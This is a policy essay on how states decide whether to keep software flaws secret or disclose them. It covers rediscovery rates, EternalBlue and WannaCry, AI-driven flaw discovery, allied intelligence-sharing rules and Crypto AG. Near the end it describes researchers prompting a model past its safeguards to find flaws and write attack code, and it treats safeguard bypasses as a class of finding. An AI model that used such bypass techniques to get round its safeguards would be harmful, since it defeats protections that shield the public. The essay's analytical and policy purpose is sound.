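These figures come from a corrected version published in October 2017. The original, published that July, gave a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent, which people still quote. It wrongly counted some Chrome reports as rediscoveries when they were duplicates filed by Google's own automated testing system or repeat reports from one person. In the original, Herr and colleagues also combined their rates with an estimate of the NSA's holdings to suggest that rediscovered government secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped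 that calculation from the revision because nobody outside government knows what the flaws held by the NSA are like.

The two teams disagree most about the early months. Ablon and Bogart found less than one per cent exposed within 90 days, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5 per cent of Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of Android flaws rediscovered in that time. Herr and colleagues objected that Ablon and Bogart's RAND data were few and secret, so nobody could check them. Ablon and Bogart could reply that their exploits resemble a state's arsenal, while the flaws people report to vendors are a broader mix and may be easier to find. The gap looks smaller over a year, for which RAND's life-expectancy figure implies about 13 per cent and Herr and colleagues found 12.7 per cent, though the match is partly luck because the teams were measuring different things.

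Even a small yearly chance of rediscovery adds up. If the chance is r each year and stays constant, the chance within three years is 1 − (1 − r)³. The table applies this formula to the hospital flaw, assuming every rediscovery is hostile, and gives the expected harm to compare with the 60 that secrecy is worth. No study has measured the 50 per cent rate, which is an assumption.

| Rediscovery per year | Within three years | Expected harm, w = 0 | Expected harm, w = 1 |
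|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% | 13 | 24 |
| 12.7% | 33% | 27 | 50 |
| 20% | 49% | 39 | 73 |
| 50% (assumed) | 88% | 70 | 131 |

At either of the two lower rates, the United States keeps the flaw secret even if it cares about Canadians as much as Americans. At 20 per cent, roughly the Android rate, the decision depends on w. At 50 per cent, even a purely selfish state would disclose the flaw.

Rediscovery by anyone is only a proxy for p. Most of the people in these records told the vendor or the public what they had found, which usually leads to a patch, so counting them as hostile exaggerates the danger. But a foreign intelligence service that finds a flaw keeps quiet, and neither team could count discoveries that nobody revealed. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued similarly in 2017 that how often secret flaws become public is not quite what critics of stockpiling want to know.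 Ablon and Bogart accept this and suggest that two rival stockpiles might overlap more than their figures imply, because both sides use similar techniques, or less, because each may stop looking once it has a few ways into a target.

### EternalBlue and the National Health Service

A hostile party can also steal knowledge of a flaw, as happened with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. An attacker could send malformed messages to another computer and make it run any code they supplied, without anyone at the other end clicking on anything.

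The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had gathered a remarkable amount of intelligence with it. Officials had discussed whether the flaw it exploited was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, and decided to keep it secret. If the Post's timing is right, the NSA was using the exploit by early 2012, when other agencies did not yet take part in its reviews of software flaws.

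In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. Its members have never been publicly identified. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, according to the Post, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine, appeared on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them. The British and American governments later blamed North Korea.

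Britain's National Audit Office reported in October 2017 that WannaCry had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS had identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was over 19,000. Patients in five areas had to travel further to reach an emergency department. The damage might have been worse if a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not stopped the worm the day the attack began by registering a web address that it checked before running. In 2018 the British health department put the cost at £92 million.

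The NHS arguably deserves much of the blame for this. The patch was two months old, its technology body had told trusts to install it, and the audit office concluded that every infected organisation could have protected itself with fairly simple measures. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported.

But the hospitals had two months to install the patch. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw at the start, they could have had it for five years, and by 2017 most computers would have received it through routine updates or replacement. Even Windows XP, which some NHS equipment still used, would have received the fix through a regular update, because Microsoft supported it until April 2014. The late warning helped anyone who patched quickly, but hospitals seldom do.

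For the United States, the NHS's losses were H_partner, because Britain is one of its closest intelligence allies. It is not publicly known whether GCHQ already knew about the flaw. If it did, part of the British government was also keeping the secret that left British hospitals exposed. H_own was also substantial. In June 2017 another attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue and did far more damage worldwide, including to American companies such as the drug maker Merck. Britain and the United States attributed it to the Russian military.

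An adversary can also learn of a secret flaw by observing an attack that uses it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it calls Buckeye, which other researchers have linked to China, had been using a version of an NSA tool in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. To install it, Buckeye used a Windows flaw that Microsoft later fixed in the same update as EternalBlue's. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely recorded the network traffic from an NSA attack and rebuilt the tool from it. If so, p is not independent of V, because each use of an exploit gives the target a chance to capture it. Neither of the 2017 studies measures that risk.

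### What AI does to the calculation

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI models are raising p, at least for flaws that they can find. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports on the Linux kernel's private security list, said in a comment quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By spring 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, and every day different people were reporting the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May the kernel's maintainers wrote in their documentation that bugs found with AI tend to surface among several researchers at once, often on the same day (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). In a message quoted by Tom's Hardware, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, concluded that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

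This does not provide a yearly rate. The people reporting duplicates were well-intentioned and were pointing similar tools at one of the most heavily examined programs in the world. An intelligence agency's best flaws may come from methods that nobody else has. But in December 2026 two laboratories separately found weaknesses in encryption, so simultaneous discovery isn't confined to simple bugs. It doesn't require the most advanced model either. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, describes how the engineer Niels Provos replicated findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by connecting weaker models already on sale to better supporting software. Since the best open models trail closed ones by only some months, an agency that finds a flaw with a commercial model should probably assume that a rival can find it within the year. For such flaws, a 50 per cent yearly chance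 of rediscovery is a plausible guess.

The effect on V depends on whose product has the flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, to search their own and open-source software for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Flaws credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm. The share of their flaws that attackers were already using when disclosed fell by about 70 per cent.

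The firms include Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, whose products run in government offices everywhere. These vendors now use AI to search their own products for flaws, so a spy with a secret way into one of them should expect to lose it sooner, which lowers V. Flaws in Chinese products have lost less of their value to American agencies, because Chinese vendors have had to search with weaker models. Outside researchers may narrow that gap. Mosk found that once the American firms were searching their own code, researchers who had specialised in it moved to other vendors' code, including, in a few cases, Chinese code.

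V may even rise for the flaws that survive. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that AI will clear up the obvious flaws first but leaves open whether it will find the subtle ones. If it does not, any subtle flaw an agency holds will be scarcer than before.

Patching has not sped up to match. Mosk found that vendors fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before, and that the Linux distributions that pass fixes on to users still took a median of one day. Those measurements cover only disclosed and fixed flaws, and they do not show when users installed the patches. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May 2026, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws among those Mythos Preview found in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of them. The maintainers had patched 75, and several asked Anthropic to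 slow down.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this as a queue. If a project can fix 10 flaws a week and receives 30, the backlog grows by 20 a week and passes a thousand within a year. Finding flaws faster then mostly lengthens the list of unrepaired ones, which is dangerous if it leaks.

The same backlog raises D. According to a tracker cited by Aspen Digital, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack is under a day. Yet organisations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully resolve flaws that the American government lists as already under attack. This gives attackers more time to exploit whatever a patch reveals. The problem is worse for old equipment that vendors no longer support, because attackers learn of the flaw from its disclosure and no patch follows.

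AI therefore pushes the formula in both directions. If D rises from 10 to 40, with the table's assumed 88 per cent and V still at 50, secrecy is worth 90. A state that ignores its partners then withholds (90 against 70), while one that gives them full weight discloses (90 against 131). The decision again depends on how much the state values its partners, whereas the higher p alone had settled it when D was 10.

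A state can lower D, however, by using a delay to prepare patches and warn the most exposed users. In the abstract that Schneier posted, Hathaway calls for faster repair, large-scale coordination of patches and investment in automated fixes before adversaries exploit the backlog. Each of these would also lower D and weaken the honest case for withholding, so a state that still withheld would have to justify it by V.

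### If there is always another flaw

An abundance of flaws can also be a reason to keep one secret. Suppose the American government discloses the user-name flaw and the vendor patches it. If the hospital program has fifty other flaws that a model can find in a weekend, a criminal will use one of those, and the patients are hardly safer. Ablon and Bogart argued in 2017 that where another flaw usually exists, disclosing one protects people only modestly, and some may conclude that stockpiling is reasonable. In the formula, H should then include only the extra harm that this flaw makes possible. If H_own falls from 80 to 20 and H_partner from 70 to 15, the expected harm at p = 0.5 is 17.5 even for a state that counts harm to its partners in full, well below the 60 that secrecy is worth.

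One of Mosk's results fits this view. The Glasswing firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The exploited share therefore fell partly because the total number of disclosed flaws rose. Mosk interprets the result to mean that the firms found flaws that attackers had not reached. That may be true, but the data cover only a few months and do not yet show that the extra repairs left attackers short of flaws to use.

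The CIA can look for another flaw too, which weakens the argument. If it can find a replacement in a weekend, V is also small. With V down to 10, secrecy is worth 20 against an expected harm of 17.5, so the two are nearly equal. The advantage then depends on who can replace a lost flaw more easily. A rich intelligence service with early access to the best models should do so faster than a criminal gang, so disclosure hurts the service less than it hurts the gang, although cheap open models are narrowing the difference.

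Flaws are also far from interchangeable. EternalBlue worked on a huge number of machines, needed no mistake by the user, and let an attack spread by itself. WannaCry's makers took it ready-made, and there is little reason to think they could have quickly found something equally good. The argument from abundance is fairly strong for ordinary flaws. It is weakest for the flaws an agency most wants to keep, because wide reach and reliability raise both V and H.

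## How allied states share or withhold secret weaknesses

Suppose the American review board keeps the hospital flaw secret, but a State Department official wants to warn Canada. The charter permits a classified warning. What Canada could do with it depends on the same rules that allies apply to agents' reports and satellite photographs. Allies worked out those rules long before software flaws were a concern.

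### Who may pass a secret on

Under the main rule, originator control, a state may pass on intelligence it receives from another state only with the supplier's consent. If the CIA tells Canada's signals intelligence agency about the flaw, the agency cannot warn a hospital in Toronto, or the French, until the CIA agrees. The supplier can also attach a caveat restricting how the recipient uses the information, such as allowing it to protect networks but not to make arrests. In 2002 the United States sent a Canadian engineer, Maher Arar, to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian public inquiry later found that the Canadian police had given American agencies inaccurate information about him without attaching caveats.

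Under the need-to-know rule, even an official with the right nationality and security clearance may read a secret only if the job requires it. The people who most need to know about the hospital flaw are hospital technicians, and hardly any of them have a clearance.

No international court enforces originator control, so states that supply intelligence enforce it themselves by sharing less or threatening to. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told Britain about their treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary had argued that publication would break the rule and damage the flow of intelligence. The judges took this argument seriously, but an American court had already made the substance public. The White House said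 it was disappointed, and in 2013 Parliament passed a law that stops courts from ordering the release of most intelligence material in cases of this kind.

The rules on sharing are loosest inside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a British-American agreement of March 1946, which the NSA and GCHQ published in 2010. The two countries promised each other an unrestricted exchange of their work on foreign communications, including codebreaking, except where one asked to exclude something and the other agreed. Each also promised not to deal with outsiders on these matters without consulting the other. Members therefore share signals intelligence with one another by default and need a reason to share it with anyone else. The agreement does not oblige anyone to report a flaw in hospital software,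 though a method of reading a foreign army's messages may amount to much the same thing.

The NSA calls the other four members second parties. Countries such as Germany and France are third parties, which trade intelligence case by case and get less information and less protection. According to an NSA document that Edward Snowden leaked and *Der Spiegel* reported on in 2013, the agency could target the communications of most third-party partners, and often did.

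These arrangements need staff to administer them. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), an independent inspectorate led by a senior judge, checks how the intelligence agencies use their powers. Its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022* describes how one team at GCHQ had taken charge of documenting, authorising and removing the streams of data that go to overseas partners. A compliance manager has to approve each request after a risk assessment.

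### How to read a marking

Officials mark secret documents to show which allies may see them. The US government's 2010 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, has such a marking on almost every paragraph. Many paragraphs begin with "(S//REL USA, FVEY)", which means that the paragraph is secret but officials may release it to the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand).

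Yet each page is labelled SECRET//NOFORN, which forbids release to any foreigner. A page label normally follows the most restricted passage in the document, and at least one paragraph, on setting up the Equities Review Board, is marked "S//NF" (secret, no foreigners). An American official could therefore have shown a British colleague the outline of the process, but not the paragraph about who would run the board.

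Among the releasable paragraphs is one that tells American agencies to keep every flaw inside the US government until the process has run its course. Allies could have read the rule that kept the flaws from them. It applied to flaws that allies had themselves supplied, since the US government put those through the process too. The visible text does not require anyone to ask the supplying ally before the board decides, though the blacked-out passages may. (The 2017 charter, by contrast, recognises that agreements with foreign partners can limit what the government does with a flaw.)

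The 2010 text leaves room for warning allies later. An annex notes that network defenders may want to notify allies while patches are being prepared, and Homeland Security could send approved information to international partners.

Each of these markings applies only to the text beside it, so a releasable description of the process is no evidence that the United States shared any flaws. "Releasable" means that officials may share the text, but nobody outside government knows whether they did. Several paragraphs marked for the Five Eyes are still blacked out in the public copy, on the grounds that they are classified or protected by another law, so Australian officials, for example, could have been allowed to read passages that the American public still cannot.

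### The British, Australian and Canadian processes

Three of the other Five Eyes countries have published their processes. GCHQ described Britain's in November 2018, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which defends British networks, admitted at the time that it does not disclose every flaw it finds. Australia followed in March 2019, according to WaterISAC's *Australia’s Intelligence Agency Publishes its Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2019). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Responsible release principles for cyber security vulnerabilities* contains the Australian rules. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), has published a framework and a separate *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet*.

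| | Who decides | Default | Reason for keeping a flaw | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A technical panel, then an Equity Board, with a committee under the NCSC's chief executive for hard cases | Disclosure | A clear and overriding national security benefit | IPCO |
| Australia | A group of technical experts, then a board of senior managers | Disclosure | A novel opportunity for foreign intelligence that helps protect Australians | The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security |
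| Canada | A technical panel, then a board with one chair from cyber defence and one from signals intelligence; the head of CSE settles deadlocks | Disclosure | A very good justification, after discussing ways to reduce the risk | A review agency and a committee of parliamentarians |

Britain, Canada and Australia have nearly identical defaults on disclosing flaws, and all three review their decisions to keep one secret. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reported that Britain does so within twelve months. Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) does the same, while the Australian Signals Directorate describes its reviews as continuous. Only Australia has something like a firm rule, which is that it will disclose a flaw if it thinks a malicious actor is likely to find and exploit it.

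The larger difference from the American process is in the board's membership. The American board includes the departments of Commerce, State, Energy and the Treasury. Canada's has staff from CSE, the national police and the domestic intelligence service. Britain's Equity Board includes other departments "as required". In an otherwise friendly response, *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained that nobody had specified which ones. The group also wanted seats for industry and civil society.

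Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended keeping it inside the spy agency GCHQ. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that if the NCSC were separate, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, and the NCSC would be less likely to see them or have a say. He is probably right, but his argument only supports giving the NCSC a say and does not explain why the health department should be excluded.

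All three processes put the home country first. CSE aims to put the security interests of "Canada and Canadians first", and the Australian Signals Directorate's single objective is the safety of Australia and Australians. Britain's approach is slightly broader. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* notes that a flaw may put the UK "or its allies" at risk, although the decision is still about Britain's national interest. None of the published texts specifies the weight w that the decision model gives to harm in partner states.

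Their provisions for reducing risk may make partners worse off. If the Australian agency keeps a flaw secret, it tries to protect Australian systems, perhaps by publishing advice that happens to block the attack, which would also help foreigners who read it. CSE can deploy a defence on Canadian government networks and critical infrastructure, but this would not protect foreign systems. In the model, such measures lower H_own and may leave H_partner unchanged, so keeping the flaw becomes more attractive while partners remain exposed.

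Flaws that come from allies get special treatment. CSE considers whether an allied partner supplied the flaw and has already assessed it under a similar process. GCHQ's 2018 description of its process goes further and exempts flaws that partners have shared after a comparable review. The exemption avoids duplicate work and respects originator control, under which Britain would need American consent to disclose a flaw that the United States had shared. But suppose the United States keeps the hospital flaw secret and shares it with GCHQ for joint operations. The American board will have thought mainly about American hospitals, and the British process may then treat the question as settled. Both countries could follow their processes carefully without anyone assessing the risk to British hospitals.

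CSE's framework also allows a clearly protective delay. CSE may postpone disclosing a flaw if disclosure would raise the risk to Canadians, for instance because the vendor cannot yet handle the report responsibly, but it must resume disclosure once the risk falls.

### What the inspectors found

Britain has published more about inspections of its process than the other two countries have. GCHQ invited IPCO to oversee the process in 2018, and inspectors visited twice in 2019. They found that GCHQ made decisions about individual flaws carefully and based them on evidence, but IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it had kept secret.

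This is a good question, because a stockpile can be dangerous even if each decision is sensible. Take the RAND study's figure of 5.7 per cent for the chance that others find a given flaw within a year, and assume that the discoveries are independent. The chance that somebody finds at least one of ten secret flaws is

1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁰ ≈ 44 per cent.

With fifty flaws, the chance that at least one will be discovered is about 95 per cent. A board that looks at one flaw at a time could approve keeping all fifty secret because each was unlikely to be discovered. Outsiders cannot calculate the chance for Britain because they do not know how many flaws GCHQ holds.

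IPCO also asked how ministers could supervise the process better, and expected GCHQ to send the Foreign Secretary a first annual report. By the inspection of January 2022, IPCO was satisfied that the process was working effectively and that reasons and evidence were recorded for each decision. But it now asked how the process, which GCHQ runs for the whole government, covers flaws that other British public authorities discover or buy. A police force that bought a phone-hacking tool, for example, might not have realised that the process could apply to the flaws the tool exploited.

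Until December 2022, this oversight depended on GCHQ's goodwill. The Home Office's *The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* (2022) then legally required the Commissioner to review the process through audits, inspections and investigations. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among several duties the office had taken on without extra funding, and warns that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. It also reports that a Foreign Secretary refused in 2023 to hand over certain Foreign Office assessments, which the Commissioner did not receive until September 2024. This was the first such refusal by any public authority.

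In September 2023, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) that it was opening a review of CSE's Equities Management Framework. The letters in NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Equities Management Framework* (2025) extended the review to the police and the domestic intelligence service. NSIRA later listed the review as submitted, but by June 2026 it had published only the letters. In Australia, the Inspector-General receives an annual report on every decision, which is copied to the defence minister but not made public.

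Britain has an independent body, IPCO, that has watched the board at work and published criticism, while the United States has none. But Britain has no equivalent of the American count of 39 disclosures. Each inspector's authority also ends at the border, so IPCO can ask GCHQ why it kept a flaw but can't ask the NSA.

### Germany's unfinished debate

Germany has argued about a vulnerability equities process since at least 2018, when Sven Herpig of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published a detailed proposal for one. Part of the difficulty is that the interior ministry oversees both the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which wants flaws closed, and the federal police forces, which want some left open so that they can install surveillance software on suspects' phones.

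In June 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected as inadmissible a complaint about police surveillance powers in Baden-Württemberg, but held that the state has a duty to help protect people's computers from attackers who exploit unknown flaws. The authorities need not report every flaw at once, but they must have rules for weighing the danger of leaving a flaw open against its usefulness to the police.

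Later that year a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Liberals went much further, promising that the state would neither buy flaws nor keep them open and that a more independent BSI would lead the effort to close them as fast as possible. This would have been the strictest policy of any large Western country. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without passing it, and no published federal process appears to have followed. Germany has a constitutional duty to weigh these interests, but there is no public account of who does so. A partner that shares a secret flaw with the German government would therefore have to ask what will happen to it.

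### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of states keeping weaknesses from their allies is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. For decades, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it in equal shares. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported this in February 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history and a German one.

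Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, had supplied the US Army with cipher machines in the Second World War. In 1951 he reached an informal understanding with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, to sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved. The CIA later paid him for this. When electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, the company needed help designing them, and by 1967 it was selling a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

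A machine of this type scrambles a message by combining it with a long stream of characters. If the stream is unpredictable, an eavesdropper cannot decipher the message. The rigged machines produced streams that looked random and passed customers' ordinary tests, but repeated themselves at short enough intervals for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The weakness also had to look like a mistake in case a customer found it.

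French intelligence and West Germany's BND proposed buying Crypto AG together from its owner, Hagelin. The CIA agreed to join the Germans on condition that they exclude the French. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, each paying half, and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The BND kept the accounts and gave the CIA its share of the profits in cash.

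More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's machines, including Iran, Argentina, India, Pakistan and members of NATO, though the Soviet Union and China never bought them. In the 1980s they accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The company made secure versions for a few favoured governments and rigged ones for everybody else. West German officials were surprised by how few countries the Americans counted as favoured. The CIA and NSA were willing to read the messages of Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all NATO members by 1982.

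According to the CIA history, Britain, Israel, Sweden and Switzerland also knew of the operation or received intelligence from it. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States passed Britain intelligence from Argentina's messages. The Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs revealed in 2020 that West Germany had also shared details of the rigged machines with a secret group of European codebreaking services, whose other members were Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France. France, which the CIA had insisted on keeping out of the purchase, joined the group in 1985 and seems to have received much of the benefit anyway.

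In this case, who shared the secret depended more on usefulness than on treaties. The Americans read the messages of Italy and Turkey, though both had promised to defend the United States in a war. People in neutral Sweden and Switzerland knew the secret. Sweden had skilled codebreakers and could offer something in return, and the company was based in Switzerland.

When a government says it shared a secret with a partner state, it may mean that it told a few dozen people in one agency. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and had later used what it learned about the machines. The Swiss cabinet did not find out until late 2019.

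In 1993 Germany left its secret partnership with the CIA in Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The year before, Iran had arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know that the CIA and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned the company and rigged its machines. Iran held him for nine months. The BND secretly supplied the $1 million that freed him, and the CIA refused to contribute. By then Germany had reunified, and its leaders feared how their European neighbours would react if they learned that Germany had been spying on them. The CIA bought the German half of the company for $17 million and ran the operation alone until 2018.

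The VEP would probably not have stopped the Crypto AG operation, even in the eight years when both existed, because it covers newly discovered flaws, not ones the government designed. Crypto AG is therefore weak evidence of how a review board treats an ordinary mistake in somebody's software, but it is strong evidence that the United States would leave allies' most secret messages open to attack for decades, in the hope that no adversary found the pattern. The record includes officials' own statement of the motive and the intelligence the operation produced.

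### Flaws that agencies gave away

Agencies have also given up flaws that would have been very useful to them. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and credited the NCSC with reporting it. An attacker could take over a machine without a password or any action by its user, and an attack could spread by itself from one computer to the next. In this it resembled the flaw behind EternalBlue, which the WannaCry attack had used two years earlier, disrupting British hospitals. Microsoft considered BlueKeep serious enough to patch even Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Three weeks later the NSA publicly urged people to install the patches. Criminals did eventually use BlueKeep, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, but it didn't lead to an outbreak on the scale of WannaCry.

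The NSA's best-known disclosure came in January 2020. Windows uses digital certificates to check that a program or website comes from whoever it claims to come from. Many certificates rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the owner's public key Q comes from a private number d and a standard starting point G on a curve:

Q = d × G.

Anyone can see the public key Q and the starting point G, but working out the private key d from them would take too long to be feasible. Windows 10 checked that a certificate had the same Q as one it trusted, but not that it used the standard G. An attacker could supply a different starting point, G′ = Q, and a private key d′ = 1. Because d′ × G′ = Q, the attacker then had a working private key for a public key that Windows trusted, and could use it to sign spyware so that it appeared to come from Microsoft.

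A spy agency could have done a lot with this flaw, so V was high in the model's terms. But H_own was enormous, because the US government's own computers ran Windows 10. Outside researchers published working attacks within about a day of the patch, which suggests that the attack was not hard to reproduce once someone knew where to look. The NSA took public credit for reporting the flaw, which it had not done with Microsoft before, and its officials spoke of building trust. Microsoft credited the NSA again in April 2021, for reporting serious flaws in the Exchange mail server.

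Once a patch is public, Italy and Indonesia get it on the same day as Britain, regardless of originator control or Five Eyes membership. Some users may get it earlier. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that Microsoft had supplied the January 2020 patch early, under non-disclosure agreements, to parts of the American military and some operators of important internet infrastructure. Microsoft replied that it gives out early versions only for testing. No public account shows whether allied governments also received the patch early.

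These cases show that British and American agencies sometimes disclose powerful flaws, including flaws of the same type they have kept secret before. The cases can't show how often this happens, because agencies choose which disclosures to take credit for and keep quiet about the flaws they retain. All of the cases also involved software that the agencies' own governments depended on. A flaw in software that only foreigners use would be a harder test of an agency's willingness to disclose, but there is no comparable record of such a case.

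### When partners stop sharing

Several governments cut back what they shared with allies in 2025. The reported cuts show what can close the channels a secret warning would have to pass through, although none of them was about software flaws.

On 5 March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued in front of reporters in the Oval Office. American officials made clear that they wanted Ukraine to commit to peace talks, and the sharing resumed after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire on 11 March. The Financial Times reported that Washington had also forbidden its allies to pass American intelligence on to Ukraine, although some officials expected countries with people on the ground to keep doing so. The United States was using originator control, the right of the country that supplies intelligence to decide who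 else may receive it, to put pressure on Ukraine. It could refuse permission even though Britain already had the intelligence and wanted Ukraine to have it.

In August, CBS News reported on a memorandum that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had signed on 20 July. It told American agencies to label intelligence about the peace negotiations between Russia and Ukraine NOFORN, which barred them from sharing it even with the Five Eyes allies. This required no change to any agreement. No official reason became public, but the allies had strong views about the negotiations, and a government may prefer to bargain without allies knowing the details.

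Allies also restricted what they shared with the United States. In October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more selective about what they gave the Americans. They were watching for political interference in intelligence and risks to human rights, but said the working relationship was still good. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States information about boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean. The American military had begun blowing up such boats, and British officials did not want to be complicit in strikes they thought were illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false.

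Britain reportedly withheld the information because it feared what its partner would do with it, a reason not among the four described earlier. A state could have the same fear about disclosing a software flaw, because an ally could use the description to break into someone else's hospitals as well as to patch its own.

Close partnerships have survived worse disputes. In 1985 the United States cut off much of New Zealand's intelligence after its government refused a visit from an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons, yet New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes. Joint work on defence seems to be the most durable part of these partnerships. In July 2026, nine months after the Dutch services spoke out, a Dutch cyber-security body co-signed the advice about reporting software flaws with the NSA. Neither side has to reveal a secret for that kind of cooperation. The NSA would have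 to reveal one to warn an ally about a flaw it was still using, and such a warning would depend much more on relations between the two governments at the time.

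## How an AI evaluation finding differs from a software flaw

The United States and its allies designed their review procedures for software flaws. Tests of an AI model can find these, but they can also reveal things that do not result from any error and that no patch will change.

Suppose Arvenia's AI institute tests a new model before its release and uses the hospital program as a target. The testers could make five kinds of finding.

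- A software flaw discovered by the model: it notices that a very long user name skips the password check.
- A safeguard bypass: with its protections on, the model refuses to attack the program, but it complies when a tester words the request in a certain way.
- A measured dangerous capability: with its protections off, the model breaks into the program unaided in seven attempts out of ten.
- A test or method that draws the capability out: at first the model succeeded only once in ten attempts. The testers raised that to seven by changing the tools and time they gave it, and they now know how to do the same with other models.
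- A mathematical weakness discovered by the model: it works out that the encryption method protecting the scans in transit is easier to break than mathematicians believed. Every programmer may have followed the method perfectly.

The table gives rough answers to the questions that matter most to a partner state. The column on attackers covers the case where they learn the details.

| Finding | Who can fix it | Does a fix exist? | How soon will others find it? | What attackers gain | What a partner state could do |
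|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The software's maker | Usually, a patch | Perhaps within a year, if they use similar models | A way in, until users patch | Patch, or shield exposed systems |
| Safeguard bypass | The model's developer, but not for copies already downloaded | Partly | Hours to months, depending on the model | Help that the developer meant to refuse | Limit its own use of the model and test other models for the same weakness |
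| Measured capability | Nobody, though the developer can limit access | No | Soon after release, by running tests | A hint about which model to use | Strengthen defences before such models spread |
| Test or method | There is nothing to fix | Not applicable | Unclear | Better results from the same model | Run its own tests |
| Mathematical weakness | Standards bodies, then everyone who uses the method | Sometimes, a replacement method | Unclear | Possibly the power to read or forge messages | Start replacing the method in its most important systems |

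When a model finds a flaw in software, such as a hospital program, the firm that sells the software can patch it. The model's developer may learn of the flaw first but can only report it to the firm.

### Repairing a bypass

In June 2026 Anthropic had to quickly repair a bypass of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It had released the model with strong safeguards on 9 June, while reserving Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. On 26 June the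 government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic responded with a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. A patch for the hospital program, by contrast, would stop the long user name every time without affecting honest users.

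The remaining fraction of a per cent matters because an attacker can try again. If 1 per cent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

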